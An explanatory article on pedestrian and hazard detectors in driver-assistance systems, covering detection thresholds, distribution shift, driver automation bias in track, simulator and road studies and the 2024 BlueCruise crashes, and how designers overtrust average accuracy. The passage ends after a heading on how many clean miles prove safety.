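# Automation bias in driving, and when learned hazard detectors should be confined to roles where their failure does no harm

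## Driver aids, learned hazard detectors and their two kinds of error

A driver aid is a function in a car that informs, warns, brakes or steers while a human remains responsible for the driving. Forward collision warning sounds a chime when the car closes too fast on an obstacle ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes without the driver when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. *Advanced driver assistance systems* (Cleij, 2021), a review for the European Commission, summarizes crash studies of both aids. Cars with the warning alone had about 20% fewer rear-end injury crashes, cars with AEB about 45% fewer, and cars with both about 55% fewer.

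Every such aid needs a component that finds the hazard. Increasingly this is a learned detector, which engineers train on example data instead of programming with explicit rules. It reports hazards from camera, radar or lidar signals (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). In pedestrian detection, neural networks have replaced the older hand-designed methods because they perform better, as Feifel, Franke and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025).

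A learned detector can miss a real hazard, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a hazard that is not there or needs no action. How much either error matters depends on what the car does with the detector's reports, which can range from storing a recording to driving with nobody watching. Which of these roles should a detector hold when nobody can show its errors are rare enough?

### From camera image to brake

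Feifel and colleagues (2022) calculated that an emergency braking system needs about 22 metres to stop a car travelling at 30 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Braking on a slippery road takes 12 metres, and the car travels up to 4 metres more during the 0.4 seconds the computer needs to process the image. The remaining 6 metres consist of a safety margin and the length of car in front of the rear axle, because they measured from the axle. In the images they used, an adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall.

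The detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several boxes usually land on the same person, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes those that overlap it heavily. The score can be read as a probability only if engineers have calibrated it so that, for example, about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a pedestrian.

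The software then keeps only the boxes that score above a fixed threshold. If it discards a pedestrian's box, the car proceeds as if no one were there. Designers are free to choose the threshold after training, and researchers often test several. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, used thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and computed the miss rate at each. The miss rate is the number of pedestrians missed divided by the number present.

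A detection in one image is rarely enough to act on, so many systems add a second threshold for the number of images that contain a detection. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a sign detection system that reports a sign only when enough images in a series contain a detection. The system can therefore miss an object that the detector found in some of the images.

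*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes the steps between detection and braking in a research system whose design is public. The system performs emergency braking for pedestrians on a simulated Audi A4 with one camera and one radar. The radar software calculates the time to collision from relative speed, and a learned detector searches the camera image for pedestrians. Two further checks are meant to remove false alarms. One applies hand-written rules of thumb, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground, and the other uses a second learned model to flag unusual inputs. A brake manager signals the car only after these checks.

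The time to collision for the pedestrian at 22 metres is about 2.6 seconds. A car with several aids might already be showing an icon on the dashboard. If the gap keeps closing, the car sounds a chime, and if the driver does nothing, it brakes. All three responses can depend on the same bounding box and confidence score.

### Trading misses for false alarms

The invented scores below show what the threshold does. Five pedestrians are present, and the detector has drawn boxes around four of them and around four other things.

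| What is there | Score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing in daylight | 0.96 | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| Adult at the kerb | 0.88 | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| Poster of a person | 0.71 | – | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| Adult in a dark coat | 0.58 | miss | hit | hit | hit |
| Post box | 0.44 | – | – | false alarm | false alarm |
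| Child half behind a parked car | 0.31 | miss | miss | hit | hit |
| Reflection in a shop window | 0.22 | – | – | – | false alarm |
| Tree trunk | 0.12 | – | – | – | false alarm |
| Adult behind a van | no box | miss | miss | miss | miss |
| Total misses | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total false alarms | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.25 finds two more pedestrians but adds two false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.10 adds only false alarms, because the detector drew no box around the last pedestrian. No threshold reduces both misses and false alarms. Reducing both requires a detector that scores the child above the poster, or a sensor that picks up something the camera does not, and even then some misses remain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that no camera on a vehicle can see what is behind another vehicle.

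How low should the threshold go? Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, give a rule that makes the choice explicit. Let λ be the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the calibrated probability that a box contains a real object. Discarding the box costs λp on average, counted in false alarms, and keeping it costs 1 − p. Keeping it is the cheaper choice when 1 − p ≤ λp, which rearranges to

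p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

A designer who thinks a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm sets λ to 1 and keeps boxes with a probability of at least 50%. With λ at 10 the threshold falls to about 9%, and with λ at 100 to about 1%. Choosing λ is harder than calculating the threshold, because λ depends on what a false alarm does. A needless icon only draws a glance from the driver, but needless hard braking on a motorway may cause a collision from behind. The same detector can therefore need a low threshold in one role and a high one in another.

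Feifel and colleagues show that detectors set cautiously enough to miss almost no pedestrians also report pedestrians who aren't there. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors and tested them on street images containing 348 clearly visible pedestrians near the car. For each detector, they looked for the highest threshold that kept misses to a minimum. Thirty-seven detectors found all 348 pedestrians, and the other seven each missed one even at a threshold of 0.01. At these settings, the detectors also produced what the paper calls ghost detections, boxes that have nothing to do with any pedestrian. The best detector averaged 0.48 of them per image, and the number varied widely even between training runs of the same design.

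A detector that finds all 348 people in a test may still have a true miss rate of just under 1%. By a standard statistical rule, no misses in n independent trials shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. False detections in half of the images would not make a car brake that often, because later stages of processing discard many of them. One such stage, which requires detections in several images, can reduce both misses and false alarms. If a detector were wrong in one image out of five, at random, and the software required three detections in five images, the chance of each kind of error would drop from 20% to about 6%.

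This does not contradict the table. Five images hold more evidence than one, so the system as a whole detects better. But gathering that evidence takes time, and at 30 km/h the car covers more than 8 metres every second. The errors also tend to repeat, because whatever made a person hard to see in one image is usually still there in the next. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports road tests in which a person partly blocked the view of the target, with confidence plotted against a threshold of 0.75 and a stopping distance of 19 metres. At 10 mph the confidence began high and then collapsed. At 25 mph detection failed systematically, and more images of the same kind would not have helped.

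### A specification made of examples

When engineers write ordinary safety software, they first write a specification of what each part must do, then test the part against it. Nobody has managed to write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian. A rule in terms of pixels would have to cover umbrellas, wheelchairs, costumes and people carrying ladders. Engineers instead collect images, have people draw a labelled box around each pedestrian, and use a training procedure to adjust the detector until its boxes match the hand-drawn ones. As a result, the National Academies write, the specification for a learned component "is a set of training examples".

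Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible image. Engineers have to assume that the detector will handle the gaps between examples sensibly, and sometimes it does not. The National Academies describe a system trained to tell bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Training also favours common cases over rare ones, because getting common cases right lowers the average error most. The committee concluded that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards", for this reason and because nobody can guarantee that they perform consistently in all operating conditions.

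Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a detector was trained on and the data it encounters in use. The National Academies list three causes. The training images may omit some of the conditions in which the car will drive. They may come from a simulator, which engineers use for scenes too rare or dangerous to film, and simulated scenes differ from real ones. Or a situation that was rare in training may become common on the road, so that the detector's weak performance in it, which barely affected the average before, now matters every day.

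Taylor and colleagues measured how a detection threshold chosen for one set of conditions performs in another. They took an off-the-shelf detector trained on general photographs and used driving images from clear days to set a threshold at which it would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% at the same threshold. A new threshold chosen for night images brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image. For 11 to 18% of objects, it produced no usable bounding box at any threshold.

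This is a university preprint whose final evaluation is still to come, and its detector is not one a carmaker would fit. The test also counted every labelled object, near or far, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence about cars on sale. The pattern is more general. A threshold that is right by day can be wrong by night, and lowering it to reduce misses produces more false alarms. Recalibrating the scores does not fully solve the problem. When Taylor and colleagues converted scores into probabilities using one set of driving images and then tested them on foggy images from another, boxes with a stated probability of about 9% were real 17% of the time. Their rule for choosing a threshold would then discard objects it should keep.

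Distribution shift is hard to catch on the road because, as they observe, a miss produces no signal at run time. A driver hears a false alarm, but cannot tell from the detector's silence whether it has missed a hazard or the street is empty.

### Roles in order of authority

A component's authority is what it may do to the car, including which action it may take, how strongly and for how long. The table lists a detector's possible roles roughly from least authority to most, and shows where each falls in the levels of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International.

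| Role | What a detection leads to | SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The car stores sensor data for later study | None |
| Inform | An icon or a highlighted outline on a display | 0 |
| Warn | A chime, a flashing light or a vibration | 0 |
| Prepare the brakes | Brake pressure builds, so that the car slows sooner if the driver or AEB then brakes | 0 |
| Brake | AEB slows or stops the car | 0 |
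| Steer | A brief steering action around an obstacle or back into the lane | 0 |
| Drive under supervision | Continuous control of steering, speed or both, with the driver watching | 1 and 2 |
| Drive alone | Continuous control of everything, with nobody watching | 3 to 5 |

At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation) it controls both. At both levels the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the driver does not have to take over within the function's operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is designed to work). Level 5 has no such limits.

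SAE's own documents are inconsistent about whether warnings and emergency interventions count as Level 0. The chart that most people know, reprinted in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), lists AEB and lane departure warning as examples of Level 0, and Cleij does the same. The standard itself, SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), excludes such features from the levels because they act only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that the levels remain the prevalent scheme even though their users find them unclear, and argued for a revision.

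A bigger difficulty in choosing a role is that the levels classify functions by who carries out the driving over time, not by how much harm a wrong detection can do. AEB is classed as Level 0 or left outside the scale, yet it can bring a car to a full stop on its own, while a Level 1 lane-centring function may only nudge the wheel. A low level is therefore no evidence that a detector's errors are harmless. Because real hazards are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

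In cars now on the market, the hazard detectors with the most authority mostly still work under a driver's supervision. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is withdrawing its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year and expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models, while hands-free Level 2 systems spread. The reasons include cost, weak demand and liability, which falls on the manufacturer at Level 3 but stays with the driver at Level 2. Level 2 safety depends on the driver noticing what the detector has missed, which makes it vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output, or its lack of a warning, replace one's own checking.

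## Automation bias in drivers

A driver shows automation bias when she changes lanes because the blind-spot light in her mirror is dark, without looking over her shoulder. The best-known account is Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which draws mainly on experiments outside driving. They argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a system that has seemed reliable. Both depend on how people divide their attention, because someone with several things to do takes attention away from the task a machine appears to be handling. Both experts and novices did this, and simple practice did not prevent it.

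Discussions of driver aids often mix these terms with trust, loss of situational awareness and risk compensation. The table gives a driving example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Letting the aid's output or silence replace one's own check | A driver changes lanes because the blind-spot light is dark |
| Complacency | Monitoring a system less because it has seemed reliable | After a month of faultless lane centring, a driver looks up from the radio less often |
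| Trust | The attitude that the aid will help in an uncertain situation where one could come to harm | A driver expects cruise control to slow for a queue but keeps a foot over the brake |
| Loss of situational awareness | No longer knowing what is nearby, what it means or what will happen next | A tired driver with no aid switched on does not know that a lorry has pulled alongside |
| Risk compensation | Taking more risk because one feels better protected | A driver with forward collision warning watches the road closely but drives faster |

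The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, uses these meanings of trust and situational awareness. Trust is dangerous only when it exceeds what the aid can do, and a driver who trusts the aid but still looks over her shoulder shows no automation bias. Complacency concerns how often a driver checks, but automation bias also affects how she responds to what she sees. For example, she can look at a stopped car and do nothing because she expects her own car to brake by itself.

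### Relying on silence and complying with alarms

A driver makes an omission error when she fails to act on a hazard because the aid missed it, as in the lane change above. She makes a commission error when she acts on the aid's wrong advice, for instance by braking hard on a clear motorway in response to a false alarm from the collision warning system.

The driver does not know at the time whether the aid is wrong. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished reliance, which means relaxing while the aid is silent, from compliance, which means acting when it alarms. Either can be sensible or mistaken, depending on the aid.

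The detection threshold affects how much a driver should rely on the aid's silence and comply with its alarms. In the previous section's invented example, a threshold of 0.80 produced no false alarms but missed three of five pedestrians. A driver should comply with every alarm from that detector but not rely on its silence at all. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector missed only one of the five pedestrians, but two of its six alarms were false, so a driver should rely on its silence more and comply with its alarms less.

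A few needless chimes can be enough to weaken drivers' compliance with alerts, but most misses pass unnoticed, so excessive reliance on the system can last much longer. At Level 2, the car also carries out most of its software's decisions itself, which leaves the driver little to comply with, so the driver's main risk is an omission error.

### How checking fades

Suppose a car is alongside in one of every 100 lane changes, and the blind-spot detector misses one in 20 of those cars. So once in 2,000 lane changes, a car is alongside and the light is dark. A driver who changes lanes ten times a day would face this about once in 200 days. On nearly all the other days, looking over her shoulder only confirms what the light showed her. The check takes effort and almost never changes what she does, so she makes it less often and gives the attention to something else.

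When the aid first misses a hazard after a long faultless run, no alarm brings the driver's attention back. She has to notice the hazard, realise that the car will not deal with it, decide what to do and then move her hands or feet. A driver without the aid doesn't need the second step and is already holding the wheel. Researchers call the poor response to such a first error a first-failure effect.

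With a better detector, a driver goes longer without encountering a failure. If the blind-spot detector misses one car in 100, the driver encounters a miss once in 10,000 lane changes, or once in nearly three years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operator gets in taking over from it.

A driver who checks less because she has the aid can still be safer with it. Suppose that without the aid she fails to see the other car 2% of the time when one is there. With the aid, she pulls out in front of it only if both she and the detector miss it. If the detector misses 5% of cars, she is less safe than before only if she now fails to see more than 40% of cars, because 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. If it misses 1%, she is safer even if she never looks. This assumes that she always obeys the light and that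 the detector's misses are unrelated to her own. If both tend to miss the same vehicles, such as motorcycles in the rain, the aid protects her less than the calculation suggests.

Studies of real drivers mostly support the first steps of this account. In most of the research that the Department for Transport reviewed, trust grew with experience of the system. Dunn and colleagues (2021) observed everyday driving over 20 months. They found that drivers with experience of Level 2 were nearly twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, with the system on as when driving manually. Less experienced drivers tended to do this less with the system on. In Japanese simulator studies by Lee and colleagues (2020 and 2021), trust fell after a failure but tended to recover after a period without errors.

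Experience can also correct trust. Walker and colleagues (2018) asked drivers how well a Level 2 car would cope with situations such as rain, darkness or a deer on the road. After driving one on real roads, they trusted it less in these situations, including some they had not encountered during the drive.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

On a test track near Gothenburg, 28% of drivers supervising an automated car hit an obstacle in plain view. Trent Victor's team at Volvo Cars first reported the experiment in 2018. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later used the videos to time each driver's response (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

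The 76 drivers each spent 30 minutes at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told them to supervise at all times and warned them about the system's limits, giving objects in the lane as one example. Sixty had received classroom training on this. If a driver looked away too long or too often, a reminder appeared on the instrument display.

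After half an hour, the car in front swerved, revealing either a full garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a car, about three seconds ahead. The drivers had already glimpsed it as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The Volvo neither braked nor warned the drivers, and 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

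Afterwards the drivers rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Pipkorn and colleagues placed 46 of them in a high-trust group, 26 in a low-trust group and four in between. All 21 who crashed were in the high-trust group, possibly because drivers in that group steered later. Both groups first showed surprise at about the same time, typically about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but low-trust drivers began to steer 1.9 seconds before it and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before it. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that 0.8-second difference.

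So the high-trust drivers noticed that something was wrong about as early as the others, but then waited. In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. Complacency also contributed, since about 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Among the 60 trained drivers, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could let go. Those who had to hold it did not steer any earlier. An earlier failure did not reliably put drivers on guard either. Halfway through the drive, the car had drifted out of its lane with the 16 drivers who had only written instructions. Six did nothing about the drift, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag.

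The 28% figure is a poor guide to the risk on real roads. The route had no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, the drivers knew they were in a study, and a test leader sat behind them. No group drove the same route manually, so it is unclear how many drivers would have hit the bag without automation. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, when the outcome may have influenced their answers. The 2021 paper analyses the same drivers more closely, so it is not a second experiment. The two papers do establish that a driver can have her eyes on the road, and even her hands on the wheel, and still rely on the car to avoid the hazard.

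### Vigilance and hazard recognition in simulators

Monitoring for a long time is difficult even for people who have no reason to trust the machine. In an experiment by Rice University and Texas Tech, described in *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (Auto Dealer Today, 2019), 60 licensed drivers sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They did not have to steer, brake or accelerate. They only had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions, sticking out into their lane, from vehicles that had stopped safely.

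By the end of the drive, accuracy had fallen by 7% to 21%, and the highest score was just under 88%. Pat DeLucia, one of the researchers, suggested complacency as one explanation. But the researchers had told the drivers that the automation could not detect this hazard, so the lack of a warning gave them no reason to think the road was clear. The decline looks more like a limit on sustained attention, which would affect even a driver whose trust perfectly matched the system's abilities.

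Greenlee and colleagues (2022) compared Level 2 automation with manual driving in a simulator study summarized by the Department for Transport. Drivers' performance in watching for hazards declined in both conditions, so automation does not explain all of the decline, but it declined more with Level 2 engaged. Drivers using automation also reported more nonexistent hazards as the drive went on, while manual drivers reported fewer.

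Drivers using automation may not notice that their performance has dropped. In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Sydney in which participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. Those with automation rated their situational awareness higher than the others did, but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true both of hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and of unexpected ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The article, written for the university, gives no figures for the delay, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. If this mismatch between drivers' ratings and their reactions is real, asking drivers whether they feel alert is a poor way to test a driver aid.

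*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when automation fails silently but the driver expects it to fail. Twenty-four drivers at Delft University of Technology wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h and steered along a pre-recorded path. In every automated trial, that path led into a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect him. Drivers were warned that the automation was unfinished and could cause collisions, then each did eight of these trials, which lasted less than two minutes each.

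The researchers compared two ways of sharing the steering. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time, so the driver felt the automation's steering and continually corrected it. Under traded control, only one of them steered at a time, and the driver took over by turning the wheel firmly enough. Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner under shared control and kept a larger margin to the motorcyclist. Some of the gap in reaction time may come from how it was measured. The researchers timed the reaction from the moment the driver's force opposed the automation's in shared control, and from the moment the driver gained authority in traded control.

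Failures came every two minutes, so the Delft drivers had no long faultless run in which to become complacent, and the experiment cannot show how automation bias builds up. It suggests that a driver who keeps doing some of the steering responds faster than one who only steps in when needed. Contrary to the team's prediction, drivers tended to give higher ratings for "sufficient control" in trials where they had reacted more slowly, a result that recalls the Macquarie study. George and colleagues treat these findings as preliminary because the drivers were few, young and from one university.

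### From simulators to roads

The Department for Transport's review drew on 19 studies of attention and awareness, ten of them in real cars. Drivers using Level 2 automation generally paid less attention to the road, checked their mirrors less and anticipated fewer hazards than those driving manually. They also tended to be more tired, although Ahlström and colleagues (2021) found the extra sleepiness mainly at night in their tests on a Swedish motorway. There were exceptions. Tesla owners whom Shutko and colleagues (2018) observed in everyday driving kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on.

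The 14 studies disagree about how Level 2 affects workload, meaning the effort that driving demands. Most found little or no difference, but some found that it raised workload and others that it lowered it. The way workload is measured seems to affect the result. Studies that found a lower workload mostly used drivers' own ratings of how hard they were working, whereas those that found a higher one mostly used physical measures such as heart rate or reaction time. Stapel and colleagues (2019) used both kinds of measure with the same drivers. Those used to automation said that it reduced their workload and newcomers said that it made no difference, but the physical measures rose in both groups.

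Results on engagement are also mixed. Several studies found drivers as engaged with Level 2 as without it, but all of them tested people new to the system on real roads. Real danger, which a simulator lacks, may have kept these drivers alert, or the novelty may have, and the studies cannot separate the two explanations. McDonnell and colleagues (2024) give some support to the novelty explanation. They found that six weeks of practice on the road lowered drivers' workload on simple stretches but not on a winding mountain highway.

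Simulator results are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect on real roads than to its size. Drivers also tend to look away and take up other tasks in naturalistic studies, where they use their own or borrowed cars as they please. But the amount of slowing and the share of drivers who miss a hazard depend on how real the danger feels, how long the drive lasts and how well the driver knows the system. Even road experiments usually put a researcher in the car and last for a single drive, which is too short for habits to form. Simulators may exaggerate inattention because nothing is at stake, while short tests may understate it because drivers have not yet relaxed.

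The review also warns policymakers against relying too heavily on Level 2 research when they regulate newer systems. Some of these can start and complete a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, without input from the driver, who remains responsible for it. A driver who decides to change lanes has a reason to look first. When the car starts the manoeuvre, she must notice this and check the gap after the decision has been made, perhaps with her hands off the wheel. The review calls for separate studies of attention and control in these systems. It found only one Level 2 study from the UK, so its conclusions for British roads rest mostly on studies of drivers elsewhere.

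### Warnings that improve driving and warnings that worsen it

A simple warning can also change how people drive when no hazard is near. Ashish Agarwal of the University of Texas and two colleagues analysed sensor data from 195,743 cars that one large manufacturer sold in 2018 and 2019. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* reports the results, adjusted for differences between the cars and their drivers.

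| Aid | Hard braking per day | Speeding per day | Change in speeding with each further month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot detection | 6.76% less | 9.34% less | 0.40% less |
| Lane departure and forward collision warnings | 5.65% more | 5.34% more | 0.32% more |

Agarwal explains the difference by the kind of thinking each aid prompts. A blind-spot light gives the driver time to consider the situation and learn from it. A collision or lane departure warning requires an instant reaction, from which the driver learns little, and the driver takes more risk because of the added protection. The sensor data can't confirm this explanation, because they record what the car did and not what the driver was thinking.

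Risk compensation is a different error from automation bias. A driver who speeds because she counts on the warning to make up for her reduced safety margin may still watch the road as carefully as ever. But if the detector misses a hazard, she has less time to respond, even if she sees it at once.

More speeding and hard braking do not necessarily mean more crashes, and some of the extra hard braking may be drivers responding to the collision warning as intended. People who buy cars with particular aids may also differ in ways that the adjustment did not capture. The crash studies that Cleij summarizes still point to a benefit from forward collision warning. A warning can prevent crashes in emergencies and encourage faster driving the rest of the time. If it does both, the crash figures already include some of the harm from faster driving.

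### The BlueCruise crashes

In two fatal crashes in 2024, both the driver and the detector failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. Each crash involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways.

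At about 9:50 p.m. on 24 February 2024, one of these cars hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. According to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026), another driver said that the Honda's tail lights and hazard lights were off. The NTSB records that this witness had been ahead of the Ford in the same lane and steered around the Honda. An attentive driver could therefore avoid it, at least from her position.

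Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. Investigators concluded that the navigation display had probably distracted the driver, as Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* adds that the car had issued two alerts to watch the road in the 30 seconds before the crash. BlueCruise did not detect the Honda, and AEB did not respond to it.

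On 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. At about 3:16 a.m., it struck a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota stopped in front. Two people died. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The NTSB blamed the driver's failure to respond on the effects of alcohol, which cannabis may have made worse, and on distraction, probably from a phone. It attributed the distraction to the driver overrelying on the automation and misusing it.

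The San Antonio crash is better evidence of automation bias, because alcohol could have caused the Philadelphia crash in a car with no automation. Even in San Antonio, investigators inferred "overreliance" from one person's behaviour, and drivers also look at navigation displays in ordinary cars. Two crashes cannot show whether BlueCruise raises or lowers the risk per mile. The data for that comparison are poor because, as Skores reports, no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash.

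Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the board's account, and it makes the driver's position harder, because a working system can fail to respond to a stationary car at highway speed without giving any sign.

In March 2026 the board called for federal performance standards, crash data recording and better driver monitoring, and it asked Ford to change BlueCruise to reduce speeding and improve drivers' attention. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably also take their minds off driving. The evidence is mixed. Cahour and colleagues (2021), in the UK review, found slower responses and wider lane deviations among drivers with their hands off the wheel, whereas requiring drivers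 to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes on the Gothenburg track.

### What training and displays change

Telling drivers what the system cannot do may achieve little. In the Gothenburg experiment, 16 of the 60 drivers with classroom training crashed into the kind of obstacle that the class had covered. In a survey by DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), drivers who believed they understood their Level 2 system trusted it more, but their scores on a knowledge test were not linked to trust. Owners of cars with these systems knew no more about them than people who had never owned one. However, a survey in China by Zhang and colleagues (2024) found less trust and less reliance among drivers with better understanding, so knowledge may help some groups.

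DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared a training video on the system's limitations with one that stressed the driver's responsibility. An online study found few differences between them. In a simulator, where all the drivers also received reminders to watch the road, those who had seen the responsibility video took fewer long glances at a secondary task and took over sooner when a conflict developed, but the limitations video had neither benefit.

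A driver who follows the general rule that she must always be the one to act does not have to recall the right item from a long list of limitations at the right moment. Yet the Gothenburg class taught both the rule and the limitations, and more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. DeGuzman's result is promising, but it comes from one simulator study and does not show whether the effect lasts through months of faultless driving.

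Reminders change where drivers look. In an earlier round of the Gothenburg experiment, 11 of 30 drivers without reminders looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers in the next round, who had reminders and fuller instructions, looked away for that long, but some still expected the car to steer around the bag, and crashed.

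Displays have more possible uses, but most of the proposals in the Department for Transport's review are untested recommendations. Displays could address mode confusion, when a driver believes that the automation is still on after it has handed back control. Wilson and colleagues (2020) saw this repeatedly on Australian roads and blamed unclear signals from the car. Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that drivers responded more safely if they learned about the layout of the road ahead before taking over. Spoken messages did not improve situational awareness in a study by Uchida and colleagues (2019).

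Some display studies measure success by how much drivers trust the car. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested several designs on 22 people, who trusted the car most when it gave detailed information through both sound and pictures. Such a display could make a driver who already trusts the car too much trust it even more.

Landry and colleagues (2022) propose projecting markers onto the windscreen to highlight the objects the system is responding to. A stopped car with no marker would then be a visible sign of a miss, which today's systems mostly lack. But the driver would have to notice that the marker was absent, and after months of correct markers she might come to assume that anything unmarked is not a hazard.

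## How designers come to trust a detector too much

Engineers know far more about a detector than the people who drive with it, because they have its test results, driving logs and code. They can still trust it too much, by giving it more authority than the evidence supports or by leaving out a backup that would have caught its errors. They may judge it by its average accuracy, take a clean record as proof that it is safe, assume it is ready because a demonstration went well, or count on the driver to correct its mistakes.

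### Good averages and rare scenes

Engineers usually test a detector on images from the same collection that supplied its training data. If the collection has few images of people pushing bicycles across dark roads, the test will too, and the detector can miss nearly all of those people with little effect on its score.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The detector finds 99% of the other 9,900 but only 40% of these 100, so its overall score is 98.4%. If it missed all 100, it would still score 98.0%. Improving the common cases from 99% to 99.5% would add about 50 detections, while doubling the rate in the rare case to 80% would add only 40, so an engineer trying to raise the score would gain more by working on the common cases. On the road, the rare case may matter more, because a driver also struggles to see someone in the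 dark and is less likely to make up for the detector's miss.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rarer than others. A larger or more faithful sample of ordinary traffic therefore does not remove the problem. They add that training cannot also serve as a safety check. Training adjusts the detector until it agrees with its examples, so that agreement is not independent evidence that the detector works.

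Habits from machine-learning research contribute to this overtrust. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar by members of the National Academies committee cited earlier. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University said that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. The committee's chair, George Pappas, said that researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, but that a safety-critical system should have an error rate of about one in a billion. He did not say whether he meant errors per image, per hour or per journey, and one wrong image rarely causes a crash. But 97% accuracy leaves a 3% error rate, which is 30 million times one in a billion. Even if later processing removed 99.9% of those errors, the remaining rate would be 30,000 times the target.

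In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Missy Cummings (2021) cites research from 2018 in which image-recognition networks failed on familiar objects in unusual poses. She writes that a motorcycle lying on the ground after an accident may not register as a motorcycle at all. A detector could score very well on motorcycles if nearly all those in its test images were upright, and then fail when a rider has fallen and needs the car to stop.

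Engineers commonly respond to such a failure by collecting more examples of it. Cummings doubts that they can keep this up, because every new type of sensor and every new condition requires more data. Dietterich proposes a permanent process that detects unfamiliar situations, gathers data on them, retrains the detector and tests it again. This would close gaps in the detector's training sooner, but some car has to encounter each unfamiliar situation first.

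### How many clean miles prove anything

Driving on public roads without a death is good evidence of safety only after a very long distance, even though rare scenes turn up there as often as they really occur.

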